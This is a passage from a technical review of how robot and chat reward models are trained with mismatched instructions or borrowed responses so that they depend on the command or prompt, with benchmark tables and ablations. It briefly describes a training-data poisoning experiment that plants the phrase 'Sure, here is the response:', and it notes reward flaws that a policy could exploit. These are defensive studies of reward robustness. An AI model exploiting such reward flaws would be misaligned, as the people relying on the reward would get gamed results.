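Robometer's perfect record with the bowl did not extend to the drawers. The table of drawer results uses Liang and colleagues' recipe, which subtracts up to one point per step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied that threshold to drawer attempts from the selector experiments. The probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes. It also did so earlier for the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared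 with step 295 for the right one. Opening the wrong drawer usually received a higher total reward, because the attempt ended sooner and lost fewer points.

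## Does training on mismatched instructions fix robot reward models?

Training on videos paired with the wrong instruction probably helps robot reward models tell different kinds of task apart, but RoboReward and Robometer both had this training and still failed tests that required telling one drawer from another. The method is still attractive because it mainly needs recordings of successful demonstrations, which are plentiful, whereas the re-rendering repair in the previous section needs a simulator.

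### Turning a success into a failure

Suppose a video shows a robot opening the middle drawer after the command "open the middle drawer". Negative-instruction augmentation keeps the video, changes the command to "fold the towel" and gives the new pair a low score.

Lee and colleagues call this "inverse-HER" because it is the opposite of hindsight experience replay (HER), a 2017 technique. If a robot fails to put a cup on a shelf and leaves it on the table, HER relabels the attempt as a success at putting the cup on the table. This helps when successes are scarce, but nearly all robot demonstrations succeed, so what they lack is examples of failure.

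The new pair also increases the error of a scorer that ignores the command. If the same video is labelled 5 under one command and 1 under another, such a scorer minimises its squared error by giving 3 to both, which is two points off each time.

How much the model has to learn from the instruction depends on which mismatched instruction is used, since "fold the towel" is much easier to reject than "open the top drawer".

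### Earlier ways of making negatives

The earliest of these methods kept the instruction the same. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) trained a reward model to distinguish states that satisfied an instruction from states that a learning agent reached while trying to follow it. It labeled all of the agent's states as failures, so more of the labels were wrong as the agent improved. To limit these errors, the method ranked the agent's states by the reward model's own score and discarded the highest-scoring ones.

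*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) avoided the problem by keeping each recorded attempt and replacing its instruction with a different one chosen at random. Even if the attempt had succeeded at its original task, it was very unlikely to have succeeded at the new one, so the "failure" label was usually right.

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) trained a classifier called LOReL on the first image of an episode, a later image and an instruction. Some of the negative examples came from episodes with a different instruction. Others reversed the order of the two images, so that an opening drawer appeared to close.

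ReWiND, a 2025 method that Liang and colleagues use as a baseline, simulates failures by playing part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its progress. The rewound video keeps its original command, so a model can learn to give it a low score from the images alone.

### How Lee and colleagues built their dataset

Lee and colleagues wanted examples of partial success as well as complete failure, so they used language models to write the new commands. For the video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, mentioned earlier, the process has five steps:

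1. Qwen3, a small language model, corrects the spelling and grammar of the original command.
2. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the objects, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans four new commands for which the same video would deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The commands may only mention visible objects and must not describe something that was already true at the start.
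4. Qwen3 writes the commands one at a time.
5. GPT-5 mini checks the commands and scores against the video. If they are inconsistent, the models try again.

The results might look like this. The shelf and pot-cleaning commands are close to Lee and colleagues' examples, and the others are invented.

| Command | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put the pepper in the pot | 5 | The robot did this |
| Put the pepper in the pot with its stem pointing up | 4 | Only the orientation is wrong |
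| Put the pepper on the shelf | 3 | The robot moved the right object to the wrong place |
| Put the pepper on the shelf and the lid on the pot | 2 | The robot only moved the pepper, and to the wrong place |
| Clean the pot on the stove | 1 | The robot did nothing relevant |

Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short at an early, middle or late point and kept the original command. A clip that ends with the pepper still in the gripper would get a partial score. They used GPT-5 mini to check these scores too.

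The training set has 45,072 scored examples. Of these, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a collection of real robot attempts that people had already scored, including many failures. No task description appears in both the training set and the test set.

For the test set, one annotator checked each example and discarded it if the score didn't fit the video and the command. The benchmark is a sample of 2,831 accepted examples. The annotators could see GPT-5 mini's explanation for each score, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

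### What the benchmark shows

The table shows the average error on the five-point scale for some of the 22 models. The overall figure weights each video source equally.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
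| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The general models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Lee and colleagues trained each RoboReward model from the Qwen3-VL model of the same size, so the most useful comparison is between those two. Training lowered the error by 0.227 for the larger model and 0.187 for the smaller one.

GPT-5 mini planned and checked many of the test examples, which may have helped it do better than the full GPT-5. But it also did better than GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores, so this advantage can't be the whole reason.

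Lee and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model without some of the added data:

| Training data | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL 4B) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed commands | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus changed commands and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training mostly on successes made the model much worse than Qwen3-VL with no reward training, perhaps by teaching it to give high scores too often. Adding changed commands lowered the overall error by 0.375, which still left the model slightly worse than Qwen3-VL, and adding clipped videos lowered it by another 0.230. The changed commands may have helped partly by adding more low scores to the training data, so the 0.375 drop is not strong evidence that the model learned to use the command. Training a model with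 clipped videos but no changed commands would help to separate the two effects.

Neither addition made much difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. However, the training data for all three trained versions already included similar failures from other RoboArena attempts. The overall benchmark contains many changed commands and clips made by the same process as the training data, so it favours models trained on such examples.

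Neither column isolates changes in the object, such as a different drawer.

### Robometer's pairs of videos

Robometer's training uses real commands and doesn't need a language model to write new ones. Liang and colleagues take two videos with different commands, such as "fold the towel" and "stir the pot", and keep one of the commands at random. If they keep "fold the towel", Robometer should prefer the towel video. Robometer estimates progress only for the first video in the pair, so if the pot video comes first, it should also predict zero progress throughout that video.

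In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same dataset. If the towel video came from a kitchen and the pot video from a laboratory, the model could match the command to the setting without using the robot's actions. Taking both videos from one dataset makes that shortcut harder, although they can still show different scenes and objects.

Training also includes rewound videos and pairs of better and worse attempts at the same task. Liang and colleagues removed each kind of comparison in turn and tested the resulting models on robots and scenes outside the training data. The table shows how well the models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, measured by Kendall's tau. A perfect order scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The table also shows the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

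| Training comparisons | Kendall's tau | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| Without different-task pairs | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| Without better and worse attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Removing the different-task pairs somewhat worsened results on these tests. On a separate set of simulated tasks, it lowered Kendall's tau only slightly, from 0.919 to 0.903.

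Liang and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of "instruction grounding", but both measures compare attempts at the same task under the correct command. A model could do well on them by judging how complete each attempt looks, without using the command. Scoring every video against every command, as the researchers did for the full model, would better measure what the different-task pairs contributed.

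Their main ablations are even harder to interpret for this purpose. Kendall's tau was 0.31 when the model only learned to predict progress, 0.54 when it also learned to compare videos, and 0.64 when the training data also included failed attempts. The increase from 0.31 to 0.54 combines the effects of different-task pairs and rewound videos.

In another comparison, they trained Robometer on Lee and colleagues' data alone. Its average error on Lee and colleagues' benchmark was 0.75, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward-4B, which started from the same base model. Comparing videos therefore seems to help, but this result doesn't show whether the improvement came from better use of the command.

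The full Robometer training set also contains Lee and colleagues' data, so Robometer was trained on near-miss commands before its drawer tests. They were a small part of its training, because Lee and colleagues' entire training set makes up only about 4% of Robometer's million or so videos. Liang and colleagues also included the H2R dataset, partly because many of its scenes have several similar objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray. H2R makes up about 0.2% of the videos.

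### Learning a reward from robot actions

*CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a reward for the robot's movements. Its reward model takes a command, the current camera images and robot state, and a short sequence of actions, and it estimates whether the actions suit the command without needing the rest of the video.

The training data contain only successful demonstrations. To create wrong examples, the method replaces either the command or the actions with ones from elsewhere in the dataset. It chooses replacement commands by how similar their demonstrations are to the current moment:

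similarity = the highest value of (image similarity × action similarity) over all moments in the other command's demonstrations

Only commands whose similarity falls between a lower and an upper limit become wrong examples. Less similar commands would be too easy to reject, and more similar ones might still fit the actions. For example, the arm may begin "pick up the cup" and "pick up the spoon" with the same movement toward the table.

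The method also creates examples in which both the command and the actions are new. In some of these, the actions happen to match the command, so training treats the whole set as an unlabelled mixture of right and wrong examples.

The final reward combines two models:

reward = (1 − w) × log D₁ + w × log D₂

D₁ is the estimated probability that the actions came from a demonstration rather than the policy. D₂ is the estimated probability that the actions fit the command, and w is the weight given to D₂. Kondoh and colleagues then use offline reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on the existing demonstrations without new attempts.

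They tested the policy in simulation after moving the objects or changing the task. The table shows success rates averaged over four groups of tasks, with 100 trials per group. Each row from the third onward adds one component to the row above.

| Training method | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, using D₁ only | 37.5% | 31.3% |
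| Plus D₂, trained on mismatched examples | 38.8% | 31.8% |
| Plus a term that discourages extreme probabilities | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| Plus the unlabelled examples | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Plus changed commands when estimating future reward | 40.8% | 41.0% |

When the objects moved, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning without any mismatched examples. When the task changed, the components added after reinforcement learning raised success by almost 10 points, which would make sense if they taught the policy to use the command. But adding mismatched examples raised it by only 0.5 points. The larger gains came from preventing overconfident scores and treating ambiguous examples as unlabelled. Each figure is based on 400 trials, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

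On a real robot, the success rate rose from 5% to 20% for moving cutlery, 48% to 53% for stacking bowls, 80% to 93% for putting away clothes and 60% to 85% for racking dishes. These rates are the share of individual steps that succeeded over 10 trials per task. The baseline was imitation learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on mismatched commands.

All of these results measure the policy's success, so they are indirect evidence about the reward model. Testing D₂ on the same actions under two similar commands would show more directly whether it uses the details. (CAST, a 2025 method, applies the same idea to policies by using a large model to generate counterfactual instructions for training them.)

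### Why random mismatches mostly teach the kind of task

Suppose a dataset has 100 equally common commands, including "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer". Half of the training examples pair a video with its own command, and the other half pair a video with one of the other 99 commands, chosen at random. A reward model estimates the probability that the video fits the command. Suppose it recognises every kind of task perfectly but can't tell the two drawers apart.

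For videos of the middle drawer, the correct command makes up 1/2 of the examples, and "open the top drawer" makes up 1/2 × 1/99, or 1/198. The model has to give both commands the same probability. The training loss is lowest when that probability is the share of these examples that are correct:

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/198) = 0.99

So even after training on mismatched commands, the best this model can do is give a probability of 0.99 to opening the wrong drawer. Its average loss on drawer videos is only about 0.03. Averaged over all 100 tasks, the loss is about 0.0006, so learning to distinguish the drawers would barely reduce it.

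Now suppose half of the wrong commands for each drawer video name the other drawer. The correct command still makes up 1/2 of the examples, but the other drawer's command makes up 1/4. The best shared probability falls to 0.67, and the average loss on drawer videos rises to about 0.48. The model can now reduce its loss much more by learning to distinguish the two drawer commands.

Real training is more complicated, but this calculation could explain why Robometer did so well on videos of different tasks and so badly on drawers. The explanation fits RoboReward less well, because Lee and colleagues deliberately wrote near-miss commands.

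Some errors also come from how the model processes the video, and changing the command may not fix those. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a video in which the drawer stayed closed. When Lee and colleagues asked for a description of the video, the model described the gripper grasping the handle and pulling. That model wasn't trained on their data, but when they trained RoboReward, they left the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images unchanged. If that part doesn't clearly represent which drawer moved, training on more drawer commands may not be enough.

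### Why the most useful negatives are hard to keep

Luo and colleagues recommend training on commands that apply the same action to another object in the scene, but they don't test whether this works. Their success classifier, described in the previous section, provides little evidence either way, because it only had to judge one task and didn't need to learn what "middle" means.

Commands like these can be hard to generate automatically because they resemble false negatives, which are correct pairs that receive a low score by mistake. For example, a video of a robot wiping a table may also be correct for "clean up the spill". Training on many such pairs would teach the model to give successes low scores. Methods that try to remove these mistakes can also remove useful near misses:

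- The 2018 method discards the negatives with the highest scores. A model that confuses the drawers gives high scores to attempts that open the wrong one, so those are among the first to go.
- Kondoh and colleagues exclude commands above the similarity limit. Opening the top and middle drawers of one cabinet can involve nearly identical images and movements, so "open the top drawer" might exceed the limit for a middle-drawer video.
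- Lee and colleagues' planning instructions require commands with scores of 3 and 4 to keep the original object. They specifically warn against changing "cabinet" to "upper cabinet door".

RoboReward's instructions for checking training examples also conflict. The scoring scale gives a 1 when the robot handled the wrong object, but the checker, GPT-5 mini, must reject an example if the command names a different main object from the one in the video. It could therefore reject a video of a robot opening the middle drawer, paired with the command "open the top drawer" and a score of 1, even though the score is correct. It isn't clear how many such examples remained in the training data. If there were few, that might help explain why RoboReward was trained on near-miss commands but still gave nearly full marks for opening the wrong drawer.

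Even if these examples are kept, the training data also needs successful attempts at the same instructions. Suppose every demonstration with a certain cabinet opens the middle drawer, and "open the top drawer" appears only in mismatched examples. The model could learn to give a low score whenever the instruction contains "top", regardless of which drawer opens. It would then correctly reject the mismatched examples, but it would also reject a robot that opened the top drawer as asked.

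Commands written by a language model could create a similar shortcut. Lee and colleagues' new commands all score below 5, while the original commands often score 5. If the two kinds differ in style, a reward model could partly predict the score from the wording alone. Correcting the original commands and asking the planner to imitate their style should reduce this problem. The clipped videos should also help, because they give some original commands low scores. Robometer's different-task pairs largely avoid the problem, because the same real command can be right for one video and wrong for another.

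For the drawers, the safest training data would include videos of the middle drawer being successfully opened and videos of the top drawer being successfully opened in the same cabinet, with each video paired with both commands. The model then couldn't predict the score from the video or the command alone. The test should use cabinets that were not in the training data, to check that the model had learned more than the position of one drawer in one scene.

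## Can language reward models be trained to depend on the prompt?

Several training methods aimed at this problem have made chat reward models more accurate, but there is little direct evidence that the models use the prompt more. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that compare responses to a single prompt, and a model can improve on those without getting better at distinguishing between prompts.

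### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The robot methods in the previous section keep a video and change its command. For chat, *RRM* instead keeps the prompt and adds responses written for other prompts.

The paper's argument for this is causal. Its premise is that a person's choice between two responses can depend both on how well each one meets the prompt's needs and on artifacts such as length. If the response that fits better is always longer, we can't tell from the data whether people chose it for its fit or its length. A long response to a different prompt separates the two, because it is long but doesn't fit the prompt being tested.

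To build the new pairs, the researchers shuffled the dataset twice and attached two other examples to each original one. That gives six responses, which make 15 possible pairs under the original prompt:

| Responses in the pair | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both written for this prompt | 1 | The one people preferred |
| One written for this prompt, one borrowed | 8 | The one written for this prompt |
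| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and one of the attached examples is about boiling an egg. Then "Sydney", though wrong, ranks above both egg answers, which tie even though one is longer.

Making fourteen new pairs for each of 700,000 examples would give nearly ten million pairs, most of them too easy to teach the model anything. The researchers therefore scored a random half of the pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept only those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. For example, a tie is labeled 50%, so if the ordinary model gave the longer egg answer a 75% chance of winning, that pair would stay. The final training set had 2.4 million examples.

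Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The new model also favoured long responses less. When each model chose the best of 64 responses, the chosen responses averaged 2,992 characters with the ordinary model and 1,770 with the new one. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also describes this kind of augmentation as effective.

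In another experiment, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to about a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. The ordinary model then tended to choose responses that began with this phrase, but the model trained on borrowed responses did so less.

### Why borrowed responses mostly teach the topic

A scorer could satisfy every new label and still have a length bias. Suppose it gives off-topic responses zero points and on-topic responses ten points plus half a point per word. Responses written for the prompt always beat borrowed ones, and two borrowed responses always tie. But the longer of two relevant responses still scores higher.

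*RRM* includes a proof that its augmentation removes the effect of artifacts on the preference. This result is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't rule out the scorer above, whose length bonus applies only to relevant responses and so technically depends on the prompt. In best-of-64 selection, all the candidates were answers to the same prompt, so that scorer would have favored longer ones. The shorter responses chosen suggest that the real model did better.

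A more serious limitation is that a response borrowed from another prompt will almost never answer a nearly identical question, such as one about ROM instead of RAM. Random commands for robot videos have the same limitation.

The tied pairs seem to have added little. Policies trained with and without them had length-adjusted win rates of 52.5% and 51.7%, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary reward model. The pairs with one borrowed response therefore account for most of the improvement.

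### Remedies tested on similar instructions

Shen and colleagues, who created the Contrast Instructions benchmark, also tried two ways of improving scores on it. The first changes the training data. It makes five copies of each example with some words in the responses replaced by synonyms, represents the copies as points on a plane, and trains on one from the outer edge instead of the original. The second changes how the model scores a new response, by finding training examples nearly identical to the new prompt and response and averaging their scores with the new one, giving closer matches more weight.

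The table shows how often the model made the right choice, averaged over the four datasets. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Choosing the response | Choosing the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Synonyms in training | 56.5% | 53.7% |
| Averaging with similar examples | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Both | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

Together, the two methods closed only about an eighth of the gap between the model and people in choosing the response. This isn't surprising, because neither method gives the model examples in which a small change to the instruction changes the right answer.

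Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on examples that depend on the prompt, built in the same format as their benchmark. They call the resulting improvement on the benchmark large but unfair, since the training matched the test. Better evidence for this approach comes from the chatbots they trained, one with this reward model and another with an ordinary one. When people compared the two chatbots' answers to 500 Stack Exchange questions, they preferred the first chatbot 42.2% of the time and the second 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest.

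Usefulness ratings rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance remained at about 92%. The chatbot trained with the ordinary reward model already stayed on topic, so the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps from answering the exact question.

### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues use mismatched prompts only to measure what the model has learned, and train on the original pairs. Their method splits the reward gap between two responses into a prompt-free gap d, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related gap, which is whatever remains:

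gap(x) = d + prompt-related gap(x)

Any number could serve as d, so Mao and colleagues add the condition mentioned earlier, that the remaining preference averages 50% across prompts:

average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − d) = 1/2

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the Bradley–Terry formula. The condition comes from information theory. The prompt-related preference should share no information with the prompt-free one, and should otherwise be as informative as possible. Without the second requirement, a prompt-related part that always favoured the same response would qualify, because a constant carries no information.

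Suppose a model compares "Canberra" with the polished Sydney answer under three equally weighted prompts. A positive gap favours Canberra.

| Prompt | Gap | Gap − d, with d = −1.9 | Probability of preferring Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 5 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| What is the largest city in Australia? | −3 | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Which Australian city has a famous opera house? | −3 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

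The three probabilities average 0.5, so the prompt-free gap is −1.9. Across these prompts, the model leans toward the Sydney answer.

A binary search finds d, because the average probability always falls as d rises. If scores lie between 0 and 8, d must be between −8 and 8, and the search starts in the middle:

| Range for d | Midpoint | Average probability | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 to 8 | 0 | 0.36 | −8 to 0 |
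| −8 to 0 | −4 | 0.82 | −4 to 0 |
| −4 to 0 | −2 | 0.51 | −2 to 0 |
| −2 to 0 | −1 | 0.41 | −2 to −1 |

If the average is above 0.5, d is too low and the search moves up; if it is below 0.5, the search moves down. Halving the range a few more times gives d = −1.9. The search doesn't require training another model.

Averaging the gaps would give −0.33. An average can badly mislead when one prompt has an extreme score. In Mao and colleagues' example, one response scores a million for one prompt in a thousand and zero for the rest, while the other scores zero for that prompt and one for the rest. The first response is ahead by about 999 points on average, although it scores lower for 99.9% of prompts. The condition above gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which correctly favours the second response.

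The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. Ideally, a prompt's weight reflects how likely it was to produce both responses, which is easy to calculate when the responses came from a model with known probabilities. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts. If the question about the capital had half the weight in the example above, d would be +1 instead of −1.9, and the model would seem to favor Canberra. The prompt-free gap is therefore more useful for comparing pairs measured in the same way than as a fixed property of a model.

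### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

During training, Mao and colleagues measure each pair's prompt-free gap as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, and use it to decide what to train on next:

1. Draw a pair from the dataset and find its prompt-free gap.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, add the pair to the next batch. Otherwise, return it to the dataset, up to a limited number of times.
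3. When the batch is full, update the model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Divide the gaps found in this round into a low group and a high group, and move the threshold part of the way toward the boundary between them.

Negative gaps count as "small". If people preferred "Canberra" and the pair's prompt-free gap is −1.9, the pair goes into the batch. The update might make the model respond more strongly to the question or weaken its general preference for the Sydney answer, and Mao and colleagues count either as progress. If the gap were large and positive, the model would already score the right response higher for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and more training on the pair could strengthen that bias.

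Mislabelled pairs can look the same as useful ones. If an annotator accidentally chose a garbled response, the pair would have a negative prompt-free gap and go to the front of the queue.

On the constructed dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time, the rule selected more pairs in which the shorter response won. RewardBench accuracy for a one-billion-parameter model rose from 50.6% to 55.8%. Mao and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 300,000 ordinary pairs, comparing their rule with standard training and with RRM:

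| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| RRM | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Selecting by prompt-free gap | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

These scores are averages over three runs, and the overall averages varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. The methods ranked in the same order with a different seven-billion-parameter model and with a smaller dataset. Mao and colleagues suggest that RRM did worse because its artificial labels interfered with the real preferences.

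### When reversed labels backfire

Adding pairs whose label reverses with the prompt backfired in the experiment described earlier, in which Mao and colleagues swapped labels and added matching requests for a short or long response. The table includes the result with their selection rule.

| Training of the one-billion-parameter model | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, standard training | 49.0% | 52.0% |
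| With reversed pairs, standard training | 36.5% | 46.4% |
| With reversed pairs, selecting by prompt-free gap | 46.7% | 51.6% |

With standard training, the model came to favour the responses that people had originally rejected, even without the added request. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the reversed labels following a simple length rule, which is easier to learn than the original preferences. The Reasoning score of 36.5% fits this explanation. It suggests that the model had learned some preferences backwards, since a model that had merely lost them would score about 50%.

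The length rule still requires the model to check whether the request was for a short or long response. The model could have learned to follow that request without changing its judgements elsewhere, but it evidently didn't.

The selection rule mostly repaired the damage, but it did so partly by prioritizing the original pairs, which were harder to learn. A model that never saw the reversed pairs would also have scored about 52%, so the recovery alone doesn't show that the model learned to follow length requests. Mao and colleagues' plots are some evidence that it did, since both the original and the reversed pairs ended up with mostly prompt-related gaps.

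All the reversed pairs used the same two sentences about length. Pairs that reverse for many different reasons, such as the name of a country or the meaning of an acronym, would be harder to fit with one shortcut. Shen and colleagues' training on similar instructions was closer to this variety and improved the chatbot.

### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* introduces CARP, a method that favours responses that reveal what the prompt asked. It first trains a small decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the response. The training data has 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them written by different language models. Because the four responses to a prompt differ in style, the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common.

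A lower prediction error from the decoder indicates that a response reflects its prompt better. When the researchers compared good responses with longer or more flattering rewrites, the original had the lower error 87.7% of the time. The figure was 79.3% when the decoder's training data had only one response per prompt.

CARP then adds the error to the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(gap + k × (e_w − e_l))))

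Here e_w and e_l are the errors for the preferred and rejected responses, and k sets the strength of the effect. If the preferred response has the lower error and the added term is −1, the model needs a gap of 3 to reach the loss it would ordinarily have at a gap of 2. If the rejected response has the lower error and the term is +1, a gap of 1 is enough. The paper proves that, with perfect training, the new score equals the ordinary score minus k times the error. Subtracting the same penalty from an ordinary model's scores would therefore be a useful test of whether the extra training is needed.

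CARP raised a nine-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. These figures weight every test pair equally; weighting the four categories equally gives a rise from 83.1% to 85.4%. The researchers chose k by its RewardBench accuracy, which probably inflates the result slightly. Of the four values they tried, the smallest gave 83.0% and the others between 85.6% and 86.8%. For a two-billion-parameter model, CARP reached 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%.

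The error does little to distinguish two relevant answers. The preferred response had a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, about the same as chance. The researchers see this as an advantage, because the error adds information that the human labels lack. But it also means the error mostly measures whether a response is on topic. A question about RAM and one about ROM probably have similar representations, so an answer to either might give a low error for both questions. The same problem limits the related method of Wang and colleagues, although they ask a language model to guess the instruction in words, including its format and constraints, which could preserve more detail.

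Refusals cause a different problem, because a good refusal of a dangerous request may reveal less of the request than a harmful answer does. CARP therefore switches off the added term when the preferred response's error is much higher than the rejected one's. The smaller model's accuracy on Safety was 79.1% with the chosen cutoff, compared with 65.7% with a cutoff so high that the term would rarely be switched off and 83.2% with ordinary training.

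### Does higher accuracy mean the model uses the prompt more?

RewardBench accuracy can rise because a model has lost a bad prompt-free preference. In the Australian example from the first section, "Canberra" scored 2.0 and the Sydney answer 2.6 when the question was about the capital. Suppose training lowers the polished Sydney answer's prompt-free reward by one point. Sydney now scores 1.6, so the model correctly prefers "Canberra". But changing the question to the largest city still moves the gap between the two scores by 1.6 points, so the prompt has the same effect as before.

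That is an improvement, since the prompt now has more influence relative to style. But it wouldn't help a model that can't tell the two questions apart. Accuracy can also rise because a model has learned to prefer better responses without using the prompt. Reasoning was one of the categories that improved most under Mao and colleagues' rule, and a mistake in mathematics or code is often visible without the question.

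A reward model's dependence on the prompt can also change while its accuracy at ranking ordinary responses stays about the same. Shen and colleagues' models improved on Contrast Instructions, but their accuracy on ordinary responses stayed close to its original 75.6%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's training objectives, described earlier, also gave similar accuracy but different penalties for wrong prompts.

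The gains aren't consistent between categories either. The table shows RRM's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training in the same study.

| Study | Model size | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RRM* | 9 billion | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | 8 billion | +8 | +4 |
| CARP | 9 billion | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| CARP | 2 billion | −14.3 | +13.3 |

The original study and the CARP study found opposite effects in both categories. The CARP researchers used a tenth as many original pairs and had to adapt the method, because RRM's model takes both responses at once while theirs scores each response separately. Their Safety score may have dropped because the method labels any response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, even when the first is a rejected response that gives dangerous instructions and the second is a harmless answer to something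 else. But the original study used the same rule and Safety improved, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

Tests that change the prompt provide more direct evidence:

- Shen and colleagues ran one on the models they trained, and the two general remedies helped only slightly.
- Mao and colleagues ran one on QRM-Llama3-8B, which they hadn't trained with their method. For their own one-billion-parameter models, they plotted the prompt-free and prompt-related gaps, which they calculated by swapping prompts. The plots show a shift toward prompt-related gaps, but their rule selects training pairs using the same measurement, so an independent test would be more convincing.
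- The main experiments in *RRM* measured accuracy, policy quality and the effect of the planted phrase, and none of them changed the prompt.
- The CARP study changed the responses instead. When a long rewrite that stayed on topic competed with one that drifted slightly, the nine-billion-parameter model chose the first 64.2% of the time, up from 50.0% with ordinary training. This shows that the model became better at detecting drift, though some drift may be noticeable from the response alone.

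A simple check would be to run RewardBench on each trained model with the prompts hidden. If a method's advantage over ordinary training stayed the same, most of it would have to come from better preferences that don't depend on the prompt. If the advantage disappeared, the model would need the prompt to achieve it, and a two-by-two test with similar prompts could then show whether the model was using the prompt's details or only its topic.
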